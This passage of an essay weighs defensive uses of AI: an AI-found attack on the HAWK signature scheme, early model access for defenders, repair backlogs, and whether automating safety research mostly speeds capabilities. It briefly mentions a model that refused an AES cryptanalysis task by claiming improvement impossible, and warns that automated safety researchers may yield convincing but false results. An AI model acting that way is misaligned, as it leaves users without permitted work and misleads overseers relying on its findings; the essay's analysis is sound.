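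The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but users would have needed keys twice as long to get the security the designers had promised. That removed HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), another cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after publication.

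No one had to replace HAWK, because it had not been deployed. If the same model had found the same symmetry ten years later, with HAWK protecting websites and software updates, withdrawing an application would not have solved the problem. Every organisation using HAWK would have had to change its systems, perhaps while attackers were working on the same weakness. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, similarly argues that this is a very good time for AI to become better at breaking defences against quantum computers, because the world is now choosing which ones to use.

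The model may not have brought the discovery forward by much. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks came very close. A person reached similar results later that week. Even so, the case shows that a skill useful to attackers can protect people if someone uses it on a design early enough and tells the designers first.

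### Early access for defenders

AI companies can try to create the same advantage for software already in use by giving defenders early access to a new model. Defenders can then look for flaws and fix them while attackers are still using weaker tools. This resembles the private warnings that settled much of the older dispute over disclosure, except that defenders get the tool that finds flaws as well as warnings about specific ones.

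The head start helps only people who can use it in time. Suppose a company gives a model to the maker of a popular program, and an open model of equal skill appears seven months later:

| Months after the maker gets the model | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The maker confirms a serious flaw |
| 3 | The maker publishes a repair, and a bank installs it within days |
| 7 | Attackers get the open model |
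| 15 | A clinic that updates its computers once a year has installed the repair by now |

The bank is safe well before the open model appears, but the clinic may be exposed for eight months afterwards. The clinic may be in danger from month 3, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the maker changed. An automatic update would help the clinic more than giving the maker the model two months earlier.

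Finding software flaws faster doesn't help if people can't repair them faster. If a model finds 1,000 real flaws a month and programmers can repair 300, after six months they will have a list of 4,200 unrepaired flaws, which would be very useful to an attacker. Anthropic says that language models already find so many bugs that people struggle to check and fix them. Checking a result can also take longer than finding it. One model found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

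Large companies can hire people to do this work, but a volunteer who maintains a free program may not be able to, even if thousands of companies depend on it. If early access goes only to famous companies, they become safer while everyone else faces better-equipped attackers. The AI company also gets to decide who counts as a defender, which is the kind of central control Buterin wants to avoid. Funding repairs and automatic updates could help the clinic and the volunteer more than funding another tool that finds flaws.

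Some protective uses are much less useful to attackers. Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* describes Buterin's hope that AI will help programmers prove their software correct. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* adds that he would divide a system into a small core with very strong protection and less important parts that run in isolation. A proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw is of little use to someone looking for one. Proofs like the one for seL4 have been too expensive for most software, and AI could change that. People would still have to check that the software was proved to follow the right rule.

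### Automating safety research

The most valuable protective use of AI may be research on AI safety itself. If AI systems can do this work, a company can run thousands of copies instead of waiting years to train more people. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this could turn a problem that looks impossible to solve in time into a question of how much computing power to use. They want AI to automate safety research before it automates capability research, so that safety methods can keep up with the systems they are supposed to control. To prepare, safety researchers could save their working notes and failed attempts as training data and write tests that distinguish good safety research from bad.

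Ngo objects in *What just happened?* that making models better at alignment research is "extremely similar" to making them better at capabilities research. Both kinds of research involve reading papers, forming hypotheses, writing code and interpreting experiments. He suggests that if people had tried to automate alignment research a few years ago, they might well have invented reasoning models, and so made AI much more capable. He expects work on automating alignment research to speed up AI's self-improvement much more than supporters of that work think.

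Ngo's objection applies to training a model to do research, but it is weaker against choosing what an existing model works on. Suppose a company's AI systems do 100 units of research a month, 10 on safety and 90 on capability. New training makes them 30% more productive at safety research and 25% more at capability research.

| Choice | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|
| No new training, 10% of effort on safety | 10 | 90 |
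| New training, 10% on safety | 13 | 112.5 |
| No new training, 50% on safety | 50 | 50 |
| New training, 50% on safety | 65 | 62.5 |

The training favours safety slightly, but if the company divides its effort as before, it gains 3 units of safety research and 22.5 of capability research. Moving half the effort to safety would help safety far more, even without the new training. The actual gain would be smaller if some safety work can't be done in parallel, but the division of effort would still matter more than the small difference in skill.

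But a company can change that division quickly, while the added skill remains in the model. A funder who pays to make a model better at safety research therefore needs a commitment about how the company will use the model, and some way to check that the company keeps it. Ngo's objection is strong when the funder has no such commitment.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that language models' general research skill is improving very fast. According to Anthropic, they took one year to go from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed. To attack a weakened version of AES, a researcher built software that let a model propose ideas and test them experimentally. At first the model refused, responding that improvement was impossible. Over three days of later work, the researcher sent it only three substantive prompts, which urged it to keep looking for something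 new but suggested no method. Forming and testing hypotheses is useful in both safety and capability research, so the result supports Ngo's view that the skills overlap. But a success in cryptography can't show whether training in one kind of AI research would fully transfer to the other.

Automation could also advance capability research more than safety research. The attack on HAWK was easy to check because anyone could run it on a small version and see whether it recovered the key. Safety research often lacks the kind of direct test that capability research often has. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* warns that models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real. If that is also true of safety research, a company could successfully automate capability research while its automated safety researchers produced mostly mistakes that look convincing.

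An experiment could show how far the skills overlap. Researchers would collect safety and capability problems of similar length and difficulty, with solutions that experts could judge without knowing who wrote them. They would then train one copy of a model on records of safety research and another on an equal amount of capability research, and test both copies on all the problems. If the first copy improved by 20 points on safety problems and 3 on capability problems, and the second did the reverse, the skills would be largely separate. If both copies improved by about 15 points on everything, Ngo would be right about that kind of training.

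Researchers would need to repeat the experiment on stronger models, and on problems that take months as well as those that take a day. They should also include safety problems whose answers become known only later, such as predicting which unfamiliar situations will make a new model misbehave. A model that only writes persuasive papers would do badly on those. Until they have such results, a funder has good reason to treat a project that trains models to do safety research as a mixed advance, and to prefer projects that direct existing models to safety problems or make their answers easier to check.
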